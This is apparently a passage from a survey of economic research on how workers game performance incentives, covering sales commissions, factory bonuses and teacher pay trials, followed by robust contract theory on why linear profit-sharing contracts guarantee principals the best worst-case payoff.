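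Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, tested whether this kind of reporting was harmless accounting or diverted staff time and other resources from useful work, and found that it had a negative effect on the programme's true goal. *A General Test of Gaming* presents an early version of their before-and-after test for distorted measures. Data from a public-sector organisation were consistent with a weaker correlation between the measure and the goal once the measure carried a reward.

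Courty and Marschke (2011) wrote that earlier job-training studies, including their own from 2004, relied on the federal guidelines alone, which gave an "incomplete and possibly misleading" picture of the incentives. States had their own versions of the rules, so some agencies may have been responding to awards that the researchers did not know about.

Larkin (2014), in *The Cost of High-Powered Incentives*, studied a large vendor of business software that paid accelerating commissions, with a rate that rose as a salesperson sold more within a quarter. Suppose the rate is 5 per cent on the first $1 million and 15 per cent above that. A seller who has passed $1 million earns $52,500 on a $350,000 deal if it closes this quarter, but only $17,500 if it is her first deal of the next quarter. If she offers the customer a further 20 per cent off to sign now, she still earns $42,000, while the discount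 costs her employer $70,000.

The actual sellers behaved in much this way. According to The Baseline Scenario's *The Cost of Comp Plans* (2014), a blog post about the research, the data covered 412 salespeople over seven years and about 1,100 deals a year, averaging around $350,000 each. For each deal, Larkin worked out what the seller would have earned by closing a quarter earlier or later, and estimated the extra discount that went with closing in the quarter that paid the seller most. He put the cost of this mispricing at 6 to 8 per cent of the vendor's revenue. This figure does not subtract any benefits of the accelerating rates, which may also have made people sell more or kept the best sellers from leaving.

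Quotas cause similar problems. A seller who has no chance of reaching this period's quota has a reason to put off effort until the next one. Sanjog Misra and Harikesh Nair modelled the behaviour of each salesperson at a contact lens manufacturer and simulated what they would do under other contracts. They found that the firm would make more profit without quotas (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2011). *Bonuses versus commissions*, a field study of a firm that used both schemes, found that the bonus plan produced more timing games and less short-term revenue than the commission plan, but that salespeople on commission were more likely to neglect tasks that earned them nothing.

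People who administer quotas may have quotas of their own. Benson (2013), in *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?*, used data from 244 firms to study sales managers who were close to a personal target. Such a manager has a reason to keep a poor salesperson and lower that person's quota, because even a weak seller's next deal may be enough for the manager to reach the target. Benson estimates that this motive explains 13 to 15 per cent of the quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers.

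### Faster work and extra exam practice

*Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 126 workers who packed or assembled clocks, alarms and GPS devices at five firms in southeastern China. The firms recorded each worker's output but inspected no more than 5 per cent of the goods, without noting who had made them. The workers believed that nobody was checking their quality individually, but the researchers secretly had every unit inspected. Each worker spent about a day with a bonus for output above an hourly target and about a day with only a letter of encouragement, in random order.

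In the 2015 version, Hong and colleagues report that the bonus raised hourly output by 16 per cent compared with the letter. The average defect rate was 0.9 per cent before the experiment, 1.2 per cent with the letter and 1.6 per cent with the bonus. They estimate from regressions that the bonus raised the defect rate by 72 per cent, but a quarter of the hours had no defects, and percentage changes are unreliable so close to zero. The one-third rise in the raw average from the letter to the bonus is probably a better guide, although it is only borderline significant.

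The trade-off appeared only among workers who normally earned a flat hourly wage. With the bonus, they produced 29 per cent more and made clearly more mistakes. Workers who were already on piece rates produced about 4 per cent more, with no significant change in defects, perhaps because they were already working close to their limit. The researchers did not assign the usual pay systems at random, and the two groups did different jobs, so the comparison between them is weaker evidence than the rest of the experiment.

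Output net of defects still rose. But the bonus came to about 40 per cent of base pay, and if output rises by 16 per cent while pay rises by 40 per cent, the labour cost of each unit goes up by about a fifth. The bonus may well have been a poor deal for the factories, mainly because it was so large rather than because workers became careless.

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) describes a trial in which a Dutch charity offered prizes to teachers at 50 Kenyan schools, chosen at random from 100. The prizes, which included suits and tea sets, were worth 21 to 43 per cent of a month's salary and depended on the school's results in the government's district exams. To stop schools from dropping weak pupils, the charity gave every absentee a very low mark, 15 out of 100 on most papers. A pupil who guessed every answer could expect about 25, so a school could raise its score just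 by getting more pupils to sit the exam.

By the second year, the prize schools were 0.22 standard deviations ahead on the formula. About two-thirds of this came from higher exam participation and the rest from better marks. The difference was close to zero on a separate exam that the charity set without prizes. Teachers missed as many days as before and set no more homework, but they held more exam preparation sessions. The gains on the formula disappeared after the programme ended.

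Despite this pattern, pupils may have learned something extra. The second-year estimate for the unrewarded exam is too imprecise to rule out a gain of about a tenth of a standard deviation, and the difference between the effects on the two exams is not statistically significant. The prizes also caused no visible harm, as dropout did not rise and marks on the unrewarded exam did not clearly fall. The teachers seem to have added exam practice to their normal work without cutting back on anything the researchers measured.

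### When the goal improved too

An experiment in India had a much better result. Duflo, Hanna and Ryan (2012), in *Incentives Work*, studied one-teacher schools that a charity ran in rural Rajasthan. In about half of the schools, chosen at random, a pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day with a camera whose date and time the teacher could not alter. These teachers earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten days' work and 50 rupees for each further day, while the others earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month. Unannounced visits showed that absence fell from 42 to 21 per cent, and after a year the pupils' test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher.

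Attendance is only a proxy for teaching, but the teachers with cameras don't seem to have turned up for the photographs and done little in between. When present on the unannounced visits, they were just as likely to be teaching as the others were. Attendance and teaching went together partly because the school usually closed when its only teacher stayed away. In the multitask model, this is a case where the easiest way to raise the measure also makes the real work easier. The main weakness is that the teachers received the cameras and the new pay scheme together, so the basic comparison can't separate the effect of being watched from the effect of the money.

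Teachers in Andhra Pradesh, India, also responded well to pay for test scores. In a large trial, Karthik Muralidharan and Venkatesh Sundararaman rewarded them for their pupils' progress in mathematics and language. The pupils did better in these subjects and also in science and social studies, for which the teachers earned nothing extra. If the subjects had competed for the teachers' effort, one would expect results in the unrewarded subjects to get worse. The results were also better than those of the Kenyan programme, which paid for exam results too.

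Among manual workers, too, a fall in quality is less common than one might expect from the theory. Hong and colleagues reviewed earlier studies and found mixed evidence and small effects. Several field experiments that paid workers for quantity found no loss of quality. One of these took place in a factory where Hong and colleagues later ran their own experiment. Managers there could see the quality of the work in the earlier experiment but not in the later one. At an American windscreen company that switched to piece rates, workers had to replace defective installations at their own cost.

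The same review describes a small experiment in which a journal paid academic referees to submit their reports on time. The referees became much faster. Their recommendations to the editor, who knew the referees' identities, got no worse, but their reports to the authors, who didn't, became slightly shorter.

### Why some measures fared worse

| Case | Cheapest way to raise the measure | Change in the measure | Independent evidence on the goal |
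|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob and Levitt, suspected classes | Alter answer sheets | Reading gain of 28.8 points | Gain of 12.6 points on retest |
| Greenstone and colleagues | Report lower readings | PM10 about a third too low | No change in satellite haze at the switch |
| Larkin | Discount a deal to close it in the right quarter | Deals moved between quarters | 6–8% of revenue lost |
| Hong and colleagues | Work faster with less care | Output up 16% | Defects up from 1.2% to 1.6% |
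| Glewwe and colleagues | Get more pupils to sit the exam | Score up 0.22 standard deviations | Close to zero on an unrewarded exam |
| Duflo and colleagues | Come to school | Absence down 21 percentage points | Test scores up 0.17 standard deviations |

The figures were least reliable where the people under pressure produced or handled the record themselves and could easily change it. Even then, most Chicago classes showed no sign of cheating, and 41 of the 74 Chinese cities showed no significant underreporting. The mixed-grade classes in Chicago suggest that the temptation and the risk of getting caught also mattered.

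Thresholds are a poorer guide to how bad the distortion will be. They help to explain which deals a seller discounts and which pollution readings a city adjusts. But the Indian attendance scheme still worked, even though it also had a threshold: a teacher's pay started to rise only after ten days of attendance. Teachers could pass that threshold only by coming to school. Neglect of unmeasured quality did less damage than falsification in these cases, and did least where someone could trace bad work to the person who had done it.

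These studies don't give a general rate of gaming. Researchers study settings where they already suspect a problem or happen to have a second measure, and a school system that shares its answer sheets may differ from other employers. The percentages are also shares of different things: classes in Chicago (5 per cent), the pollution reading in China (35 per cent) and revenue in Larkin's study (6 to 8 per cent).

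Even a badly gamed incentive may be worth keeping. In Chicago, the randomly chosen classes kept 12.2 of their 14.5 points on the retest, so most of their measured progress was real. Jacob and Levitt thought that ordinary test security could greatly reduce the cheating at fairly low cost. In China, satellite measurements showed that haze was declining while cities were hiding part of their pollution. The targets may have contributed to the decline, but comparing pollution readings before and after automation can't show by how much. The attendance scheme in Rajasthan is the clearest case for keeping an incentive, because the pupils learned more.

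In Kenya, the measured effect of the prize scheme depends on which exam one uses. J-PAL, a research centre that evaluates anti-poverty programmes, calculated that the scheme raised test scores in its second year by 6.29 standard deviations for every $100 spent. This is a very large gain for the money, but it must come from the government exam, which determined the prizes. J-PAL found no long-run effect on scores.

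## What can a contract guarantee when the agent may have actions the principal has not thought of?

A principal can guarantee herself a positive payoff even when the agent has actions she hasn't thought of, as long as she can pay for the thing she wants and knows one worthwhile way for the agent to produce it. The housing association didn't meet the first condition because it paid for tickets instead of lasting repairs, so a cheap enough way of padding the count made any bonus harmful. Even when the measured outcome is the goal itself, in money, the agent can exploit a badly designed payment rule by choosing methods that earn a lot of pay for little output. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) shows which rule protects the principal best.

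An orchard owner sells the crop and pays a grower out of the proceeds. The crop is worth between £0 and £100,000. The owner knows of one method, careful pruning and spraying, which reliably yields a crop worth £100,000 and costs the grower £25,000 in money and effort. The grower may know others, such as skipping the pruning or gambling on a variety that fails every second year. The owner cannot list these methods or say how likely each one is to be available to him.

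In Carroll's model, an action is a pair (*F*, *c*), where *F* is a probability distribution over output and *c* is the agent's nonnegative cost. The principal knows a set of actions *A*₀, and the agent's true set *A* can be any set that contains it. She announces a payment *w*(*y*) for each output *y*, subject to limited liability. The agent knows *A* and chooses the action with the highest expected pay minus cost, breaking ties in her favor. Both are risk-neutral. Her *guarantee* from a contract is her lowest expected payoff, output minus pay, across all possible *A*. The model requires only that at least one known action produces more on average than it costs.

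### How a fixed share protects the owner

Suppose the owner pays the grower a share α of the crop. The careful method would then earn him 100α − 25 after costs. Any further methods he has can't make him worse off, because he is free to ignore them, so he ends up with at least 100α − 25 whatever he does. His costs are never negative, so his expected pay before costs is at least that much too. And for every pound he receives, the owner keeps (1 − α)/α pounds. Her expected payoff is therefore at least

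(1 − α)/α × (100α − 25) = (1 − α)(100 − 25/α).

| Grower's share | His payoff is at least | Owner's guarantee | Owner's payoff if he has only the known method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| 0.4 | 15 | 22.5 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.6 | 35 | 23.3 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 13.8 | 20 |

The best share to offer the grower is one half, which guarantees the owner 25. She can't count on more, because the grower might have a method that costs him nothing and yields 50 on average. That method would pay him 25, the same as he clears from the careful method, and he would switch to it if it yielded a pound more. If the grower's share were a quarter and the careful method were his only one, the owner would keep 75. But he would gain nothing from using it, so he would switch to a free method even if it produced almost no fruit.

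For a known action with average output *E* and cost *c*, the best share is √(*c*/*E*) and the guarantee is (√*E* − √*c*)², which is (10 − 5)² = 25 for the careful method. If the principal knows several actions, she should design the contract around the one with the largest √*E* − √*c*, which may not be the one with the largest surplus. Suppose the owner also knows a lazy method that yields 49 and costs the grower 1. Its surplus is 48, compared with 75 for the careful method, but it supports a higher guarantee of (7 − 1)² = 36, at a share of one seventh. Low-cost methods support better guarantees because the owner can offer a smaller share and still be sure that the grower won't choose something worse.

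### Why no other payment rule guarantees more

The owner could instead pay a bonus of 50 for any crop worth at least 80. The careful method again leaves the grower with 25. But he might also have a free method that produces a crop worth exactly 80 half the time and nothing otherwise. This method also earns him 25 on average, but the average crop is worth only 40, so the owner keeps 15. Changing the bonus at the same threshold hardly helps, since the best bonus, about 44.7, guarantees the owner about 15.6.

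Carroll proves that no fixed payment rule, however complicated, beats the best linear contract. The rule can be drawn as a curve on a graph, with output on the horizontal axis and pay on the vertical axis. Each method the grower might use corresponds to a point on the graph, given by its average output and average pay. By mixing outputs in different proportions, he could reach any point in the region formed by joining points on the curve with straight lines. The upper edge of this region, called the *concave envelope* of the payment rule, shows the most he can expect to earn at each average output.

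The grower never accepts less than he could get from the known actions, so only the part of the region at or above that level of pay matters. The owner's worst point there, *Q*, is normally where that level meets the upper edge on the left, with little output for the pay. A straight line that touches the region at *Q* and otherwise stays above it, known as a support line, can be treated as a new contract.

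The new contract pays at least as much as the old one at every output, so the grower's minimum payoff does not fall. Because the new contract is a straight line that rises less steeply than output, the owner's payoff rises with the grower's pay. Any method that gives him at least his old minimum therefore leaves her with at least what she had at *Q*. If the line starts above zero, she can subtract the constant, which saves her money without changing his choice. The resulting linear contract guarantees her at least as much as the original did.

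For the bonus of 50, the upper edge rises in a straight line from zero to pay of 50 at output 80, then stays flat. *Q* is at output 40 and pay 25. The line through it has a slope of 50/80, so the new contract pays the agent 62.5 per cent of output. This guarantees the owner 22.5 instead of 15, and cutting the agent's share to one half raises the guarantee to 25.

Nonlinear contracts can sometimes match the guarantee of the best linear one. A bonus of 50 for a crop worth exactly 100 also guarantees 25, because the careful method always produces exactly 100. But only linear contracts give the best guarantee if the known actions have what Carroll calls full support, meaning that every known action except doing nothing can produce every possible output.

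### Assumptions that matter, and some that don't

Without limited liability, the owner could sell the grower the season's crop in advance for 75 and be sure of the whole surplus. The assumption that costs are never negative matters just as much. Suppose the grower might have a method that gives him a private benefit of up to 11, such as letting his own sheep graze between the trees. Carroll shows that this is equivalent to raising every cost by 11, so the best share rises to 0.6 and the guarantee drops to (10 − 6)² = 16. If the private benefit could reach 75, no contract would guarantee anything, and Carroll accepts that his model doesn't suit cases where the agent might steal all the output.

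A grower could not realistically produce £50,000 of fruit at no cost. Carroll shows that linear contracts remain best if the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of average output, as long as this minimum rises at a constant or increasing rate. If the owner knows that every unit of output costs the grower at least 0.1, her best share is about 0.47 and her guarantee rises to about 31.5. If the minimum cost depends on more than average output, the best contract may not be linear. For example, it can include a term in the square of output when riskier output may be cheaper to produce.

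The results are the same if the principal assumes that the agent has at most one action she does not know, provided that this action could be anything. They can fail if she considers only actions close to those she knows. She also cannot gain by offering the agent a menu of contracts, even though he knows which actions he can take. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) presents Carroll's theorem alongside a similar one for a principal who knows each action's cost and average result but not the distribution of its results.

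### Drawing the share at random

The proof covers only contracts that the principal fixes in advance. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, showed that if the best fixed share is above zero, the principal can do better by drawing the share at random.

Suppose the owner tosses a coin to set the grower's share at 50 or 40 per cent, and the grower sees the result before he chooses a method. If the share were fixed at 50 per cent, the worst unknown method for the owner would be free and yield 50, leaving her with 25. If it were fixed at 40 per cent, the worst method would be free and yield 37.5, leaving her with 22.5. But a grower who has both methods will use the one that yields 50, whichever share he gets, because both are free and it pays him more. The owner then keeps 25 when his share is 50 per cent and 30 when it is 40 per cent. Her average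 is 27.5, and no other set of methods makes it lower.

In *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025) derive the best lottery. They first prove that the principal can replace every contract in a lottery with a linear one, keeping the same probabilities, without lowering her guarantee. The best lottery then draws the agent's share α from between zero and a limit α*, with a density proportional to 1/(1 − α). For the orchard, the limit is about 0.62 and the guarantee is about 38.2, roughly 50 per cent more than with a fixed share. The share averages about 0.36, and in about 30 per cent of draws it is below a quarter, too low to make the careful method worthwhile for the agent.

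The density weights each share α by 1/(1 − α) to cancel the fraction 1 − α of the crop that the owner keeps. Her expected payoff then depends only on the grower's average output added up over all the shares in the range. His payoff grows with the share at a rate equal to his average output, and at the top share it must be at least 62 − 25 = 37, which puts a lower bound on this sum. Dividing 37 by −ln(1 − 0.62), which makes the probabilities add up to one, shows that her expected payoff is at least 38.2.

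The benefit of a lottery depends on timing. In *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (Peng and Tang, 2024), the principal commits to a lottery, an imaginary adversary who knows the lottery fixes the agent's set of actions, and only then does the principal draw the contract and the agent act on it. The lottery would not help the principal if the adversary could wait for the draw. Fixing the actions before the draw seems right if the unknown methods depend on the soil and on what the grower learned years ago, but wrong if he spends the winter looking for tricks that suit the share he has drawn. The grower must also see the share before he acts, since otherwise a risk-neutral grower would respond only to its average.

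Kambhampati and colleagues show that the proportional gain from drawing the agent's share at random can be arbitrarily large when the known action costs nearly as much as it produces, though the guarantees with and without randomization are then both close to zero. The principal also has no reason to cheat on the draw, because every share in the range gives her the same expected payoff against the worst set of actions.

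### Organisations and supervisors

The other party is often an organisation. For example, the owner might hire an estate manager, who in turn hires the grower. Walton and Carroll (2022), in *A General Framework for Robust Contracting Models*, leave the other party's structure open and ask how it must behave for linear contracts to give the best guarantee. They find two conditions that together are sufficient.

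*Richness* concerns how the agent might respond to a single contract. If the agent might respond with some distribution of output, it might also respond with any other distribution that has the same average and pays the agent at least as much. The principal therefore can't rule out that the agent will find the most lucrative way to produce a given average.

*Responsiveness* describes how the other party reacts to a change of contract. Suppose the new contract pays at least as much as the old one for everything the party might have done under the old one, and no more than the old one for some distribution it would not have chosen. A responsive party still won't choose that distribution. A single agent who maximises his expected payoff is responsive, but some organisations aren't.

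In the chain of owner, manager and grower, whether linear contracts give the owner the best guarantee depends on what the manager knows. They do if she knows all of the grower's methods. They also do if she may know more than the owner but plans for the worst case because she fears there are methods she doesn't know. But if she knows exactly as much as the owner and also plans for the worst case, Responsiveness fails and a non-linear contract can be better. Walton and Carroll also prove a partial converse. Under a stronger version of Richness, if Responsiveness fails between two contracts that are serious candidates, a non-linear contract is strictly best for some way the principal could value the outcomes.

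Liu (2022), in *Robust Contracts with Exploration*, studies whether linear contracts are still best when the principal can learn. The principal hires two agents in sequence and sees which action the first one takes. She may assume that the second agent's set of actions is unrelated to the first's, includes the first's and perhaps more, or is the same. Linear contracts give the best overall guarantee under all three assumptions, although the last one needs an extra condition on costs if she knows several actions at the start. In that case, a non-linear first contract can make a non-linear second contract best, but the principal does at least as well by starting with a linear one.

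### When the agent searches

The best contract is different when the agent can keep looking for something better. *Robust Contracting for Sequential Search* (Durandard, Vaidya and Xu, 2025) changes Carroll's model so that the agent investigates projects one at a time, stops when he likes and hands over one result. The principal knows one of the agent's projects. The best contracts resemble debt because the agent earns nothing unless the result exceeds a threshold.

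Suppose a company pays an inventor to find a product. It knows of one project, which costs him 10 to investigate and has an even chance of yielding a product worth 100 or nothing. With a 40 per cent share, he expects to earn 20 from the project before paying that cost, and the company expects to keep 30. But he might first find a safe, free product worth slightly more than 50, which earns him a little over 20. Investigating the known project would then have only a half chance of earning him just under 20 more, which doesn't justify spending 10. He stops, and the company still gets about 30. No other linear contract guarantees the company more.

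If the company instead keeps the first 80 of any product's value and gives the inventor the rest, the known project earns him 20 half the time, exactly enough to cover his cost. The company expects to keep 40, the project's entire surplus. A safe product worth 50 no longer stops the search, because it earns him nothing. A safe product worth more than 80 would stop it, but the company would then keep 80. The company's expected payoff is therefore at least 40, whatever else the inventor might find.

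In the orchard, the principal worries that the grower will gamble for a high payment, whereas the company wants the inventor to gamble and worries that he will settle too early for something safe. Durandard and colleagues point out that one can read their model as a version of Carroll's in which the principal considers only the sets of actions that a search could produce. The case for linear pay therefore depends on which possibilities Carroll's principal allows for. If the company knows of several projects, it generally can't secure the full surplus, but the best contract still pays nothing for low-value results.

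### Agents who only roughly optimise

So far we have assumed that the agent finds his best action. *Contract Design Under Approximate Best Responses* (Bacchiocchi, Gan and colleagues, 2025) instead lets him take any action whose payoff to him is within δ of the best, and the principal must plan for whichever of these actions is worst for her. In this model she knows all the actions, and the rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1.

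Their remedy is to move each payment part of the way towards the principal's own reward. Suppose she starts from the contract that is best for a perfect optimiser and gives the agent an extra fraction *s* of everything she would have kept. An action that lowered her original payoff by *d* now also costs him *sd*, so he will tolerate it only if *sd* is less than δ. She therefore loses at most δ/*s* from his mistakes, plus the fraction *s* that she has given away. With *s* = √δ, her payoff is at least

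OPT − 2√δ + δ,

where OPT is what she would get from a perfect optimiser. If δ is 0.01, she loses at most 0.19. That is a lot for such a small mistake, but Bacchiocchi and colleagues construct cases with many actions in which even the best contract does hardly any better than this bound.

A linear contract still provides a guarantee when the agent has unknown actions and may not choose the best one for himself, because Carroll's argument requires only a minimum for the agent's payoff. If the grower's payoff may fall short of his best by up to 5, the guarantee is the same as if the careful method cost 30. The best share rises to about 0.55, and the guarantee falls from 25 to about 20.5.

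### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The owner who pays a half share gives up a lot for her guarantee. If the careful method is the only one, she gets 50 when she could have had 75. Suppose she thinks there is a 95 per cent chance of this, and otherwise expects the worst outcome for whichever share she picks. A quarter share then gives her 71 on average and a half share only 49, so a principal with reasonable beliefs of this kind would lose money on average by ignoring them. On these assumptions, the half share is better only if she thinks it more likely than not that the grower has another method.

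Defenders of the approach don't usually claim that people literally maximise their worst case. Carroll suggests that someone who can't write down the whole problem may be content with a contract that does reasonably well across a range of rough models. Walton and Carroll describe the worst case as a language for stating how robust a contract is.

The defenders also point out how much the standard theory requires. It assumes that the principal has a probability for everything, and its best contract pays most for the outputs that are the strongest evidence of effort. Carroll (2018) notes in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting* that the principal would have to specify exactly how likely each output is with and without effort, and that real contracts contain no such probabilities. In a simple case with two known actions, the best contract pays for one particular output and nothing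 for any other. An agent with an unforeseen way to produce that output could easily exploit the contract.

In *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, Brooks and Du (2025) discuss a criticism they trace to the economist Tilman Börgers, that the principal could instead use a richer model and a contract designed to reveal which case applies. They reply that the resulting rules would be too complicated for anyone to follow as intended, and argue that designing for the hardest environments tends to produce simple rules that also work in others. Their main evidence comes from auctions, where the uncertainty is about what bidders know, so it supports Carroll's approach only by analogy.

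Some recent work uses beliefs to choose among contracts that share the best guarantee. In *Robust Procurement* (2025), the designer first finds all the mechanisms with the highest guarantee and then picks the one that does best under the model she thinks most likely. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* (2026) similarly uses a ranked list of beliefs, in which later ones break ties left by earlier ones. This helps when many contracts tie, as in the search model. It seldom helps Carroll's principal when the known actions have full support, because there is then usually only one best contract. She could still accept a slightly lower guarantee to earn more in some cases. If the owner cuts the grower's share from 0.5 to 0.4, her guarantee falls by only 2.5, and she earns 10 more if the careful method is his only one.

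A guarantee can also fail when the designer's assumptions are slightly wrong. *Robust Robustness* (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2024) studies designers who are unsure which probability distribution is correct and prepare for the worst one in a given set. It shows that many mechanisms in this literature lose their guarantee if the true distribution lies just outside the set, because the designer has tailored them to one extreme case. It proposes adding all the nearby distributions to the set before choosing the mechanism.

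## What can a contract guarantee when only average results are known?

Suppose a principal knows what each of the agent's actions costs him and what it produces on average, but nothing else about the probabilities of different outcomes. Paying him some fixed share of the outcome then guarantees her as much as any other payment rule. This is the main result of *distributionally robust* contracting, in which the principal evaluates each contract under the worst probability distribution consistent with what she knows. In Carroll's model, by contrast, the principal knows some of the agent's actions completely and others not at all.

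An investor hires a manager to run a fund for a year. The profit, in thousands of pounds, can be anything from 0 to 100. It averages 50 if the manager does careful research, which takes effort he values at 12, and 20 if he skips it. The investor knows all this, but she doesn't know whether careful research almost always yields about 50 or yields a mix of very high and very low profits.

With a 40 per cent share, the manager expects 20 if he does the research and 8 if he doesn't. The difference exactly covers his cost, so he does the research (we again assume that he breaks ties in the investor's favour), and the investor keeps 30 on average. The spread of profits doesn't affect these figures. This is true of every affine contract, which pays a fixed sum plus a share of profit, because its average pay depends only on the average profit. Under any other rule, expected pay can also depend on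 the spread.

### When the agent can gamble

Suppose research yields a certain profit of 50, and the investor pays a bonus of 40 only if the profit reaches 100. A manager who relies on research earns nothing. If he instead takes a bet with equal chances of a profit of 0 or 100, his expected pay rises to 20, while the average profit stays at 50. A 40 per cent share of the profit would pay him 20 on average whether or not he bets, so it gives him no reason to bet.

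The economist Peter Diamond worked out what such gambling implies for pay in Diamond (1998), in *Managerial Incentives*, and in Diamond (1995), a working-paper version. He assumes that the manager can take any fair gamble and buy any fair insurance, so that he can rearrange the odds however he likes as long as the average stays the same. A proportional share then motivates effort at an expected cost of

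cost of effort × average with effort ÷ (average with effort − average without),

which is 12 × 50 ÷ 30 = 20 for the fund. Diamond proves that no other rule does it for less. The bonus at 100 also costs 20, because it reaches the manager half the time if he does the research and a fifth of the time if he doesn't. A bonus for a profit of exactly 40 is worse. The manager could hit that target half the time without research and five sixths of the time with it, so the bonus would have to be 36 and would cost 30 on average.

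Diamond also has an argument that doesn't assume the manager can take every fair gamble. Suppose effort gives the manager a range of strategies, and he can choose any of them at no further cost. A curved payment rule may motivate effort for less money, but it also tempts him to choose strategies with lower average profits. If a firm has billions at stake and a few million will motivate its manager, bad choices lose far more than a curved rule could save, so the best rule approaches a straight line. In the limit, pay also doesn't depend on how rival firms are doing, because pay for relative performance would lead the manager to sacrifice profit to change how closely the firm follows its industry. The argument fails if the manager has too little control over the odds to respond to every bend in the payment rule.

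*Optimal contracts with a risk-taking agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2020) adds gambling to a standard model in which the principal knows the odds. The agent chooses his effort, sees a provisional result, and can then add any fair gamble to it before the final result determines his pay. Gambling can raise his expected pay at each provisional result to the concave envelope of the payment rule, but no higher. The principal therefore loses nothing by offering the envelope, which gives the agent no reason to gamble. The *no-gaming constraint*, as Barron and colleagues call it, requires the agent's utility to be concave in output, so that each extra pound of output adds no more to his utility than the one before.

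The principal would like to save all the pay for the very best results, which are the strongest evidence of effort, but under the constraint the closest she can get is a straight line if the agent is risk-neutral and has limited liability. A rule that flattens out at the top is no better, because she could replace it with a line that pays less for poor results and more for good ones, and the agent would work at least as hard. If the agent dislikes risk, the best rule may still flatten out at high output, where raising his utility becomes expensive. If gambling costs him something, the best rule curves upwards, and it approaches a straight line as that cost disappears.

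The same model covers salespeople who choose when their deals close. Bunching a steady flow of sales into a short period is mathematically the same as taking a fair gamble, and salespeople earn more by doing it whenever the commission rate rises with the amount sold in a period, as it did at the software vendor that Larkin studied.

Dealing with the agent's ability to take large losses costs more. Suppose the manager could gamble the fund down to a loss of 100. His pay still cannot fall below zero, and to motivate research it must rise by at least 0.4 for each pound of profit, starting from the worst possible result. At a profit of 50, he would then earn at least 0.4 × 150 = 60, which is more than the fund makes. The investor would do better to pay nothing and accept the average of 20. In Barron and colleagues' model, the best level of effort likewise falls towards zero as the worst possible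 loss grows.

### When the odds are fixed but unknown

In Diamond's model, the manager chooses the odds to suit himself, whereas in distributionally robust models the odds are fixed, and he knows them but the investor doesn't. She therefore plans for whichever odds would hurt her most, given how he would respond to them. Li and Wang (2024) point out in *Robust Contracting under Distributional Uncertainty* that these are different problems. The table shows how much the investor keeps in each.

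| Contract | Manager picks the odds | Worst case for the investor |
|---|---|---|
| 40% share | 30 | 30 |
| Bonus of 40 at a profit of 100 | 30 | 12 |
| Bonus of 36 at a profit of exactly 40 | 20 | 2 |

The bonus at 100 does as well as the share when the manager can gamble, because gambling gives him the same average pay as the share would. The bonus does badly if research always yields 50 and an unresearched fund makes 100 a fifth of the time and nothing otherwise. Research then earns him no bonus and skipping it earns him 8 on average, so he skips it and the investor keeps 12 on average. In Li and Wang's own example, a similar bonus leaves the principal with ½ if the agent picks the odds, but at most ¼ in the worst case.

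*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) proves that a linear contract always has the best worst case in this setting, for any list of actions and costs and any average outcomes. The argument can start from any payment rule, such as a bonus of 50 for any profit of at least 80. A straight line through what this rule pays at the two extremes, nothing at 0 and 50 at 100, is a 50 per cent share. If the only possible profits were 0 and 100, the bonus and the share would pay the same for every action, so the manager would choose the same action and the investor would keep 25 under either. The share leaves her with 25 whatever the odds, so the bonus can't guarantee her more than the share does.

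If the line starts above zero, the principal can drop the fixed sum, as in Carroll's proof. Dütting and colleagues deal separately with rules that pay more for the worst outcome than for the best. They also assume the worst outcome is zero. If the lowest possible profit were 10 instead, the best contract would be a share of the excess over 10, which is affine.

A principal who knows the odds can give up a lot of profit by choosing a linear contract for its guarantee. Suppose an agent has three actions, with average outcomes of 1, 10 and 100 and costs of 0, 8.1 and 97.2, and that an outcome of 0 is also possible. The principal must offer a 90 per cent share to motivate the second action and 99 per cent to motivate the third. She keeps 1 in either case, the same as if she paid nothing. If she knew that each action always produced its average, she could pay 97.2 for an outcome of 100 and nothing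 for anything else, and keep 2.8. In a longer series of this kind, with *n* actions, the best contract for known odds can earn her almost *n* times as much as the best linear contract. Dütting and colleagues prove that it never earns more than *n* times as much, and that a gap this large requires many actions with a huge spread in both outcomes and costs. The gap is smaller in the three-action example that *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* uses throughout, where the best linear contract earns the principal 3 and the best contract of any kind earns 3.5.

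Contracts tailored to known probabilities can also have strange payment schedules. In one of Dütting and colleagues' examples, the best contract pays about 3.93 for an outcome of 5, about 2.04 for 5.1 and nothing for 5.2. A salesperson with that contract would earn more by cancelling orders to bring a result of 5.2 down to 5.

### What extra knowledge changes

The short proof relies on a world where only the best and worst outcomes ever happen, and the investor may know that this is false. Perhaps the fund has often made moderate profits. Li and Wang show that linear pay usually doesn't need such an extreme world. Suppose the possible profits are 0, 50 and 100, and the odds are these:

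| Profit | Without research | With research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 25% |
| 50 | 20% | 50% |
| 100 | 10% | 25% |

The averages are still 20 and 50, and every profit is possible under both actions. Research makes profits of 50 and 100 each 2.5 times as likely, so a profit of 100 is no better evidence of research than a profit of 50, and the investor gains nothing by concentrating the pay on either. Research costs her at least 20 whatever she pays for each. As long as she can't rule out these odds, no contract can guarantee her more than the 40 per cent share does.

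Li and Wang describe a family of such odds, assuming that higher average output becomes steadily more expensive for the agent to produce. If some member of the family fits everything the principal knows, linear pay (in their model, affine pay with a nonnegative slope) is still best. This is always the case when she knows only the averages and that every outcome is possible under every action. Li and Wang also give examples where linear pay remains best when she knows limits on the variance or on the chance of the top outcome. Choosing among contracts at random helps the principal in Carroll's model but not in theirs, because no contract in the lottery could beat the linear one against those odds.

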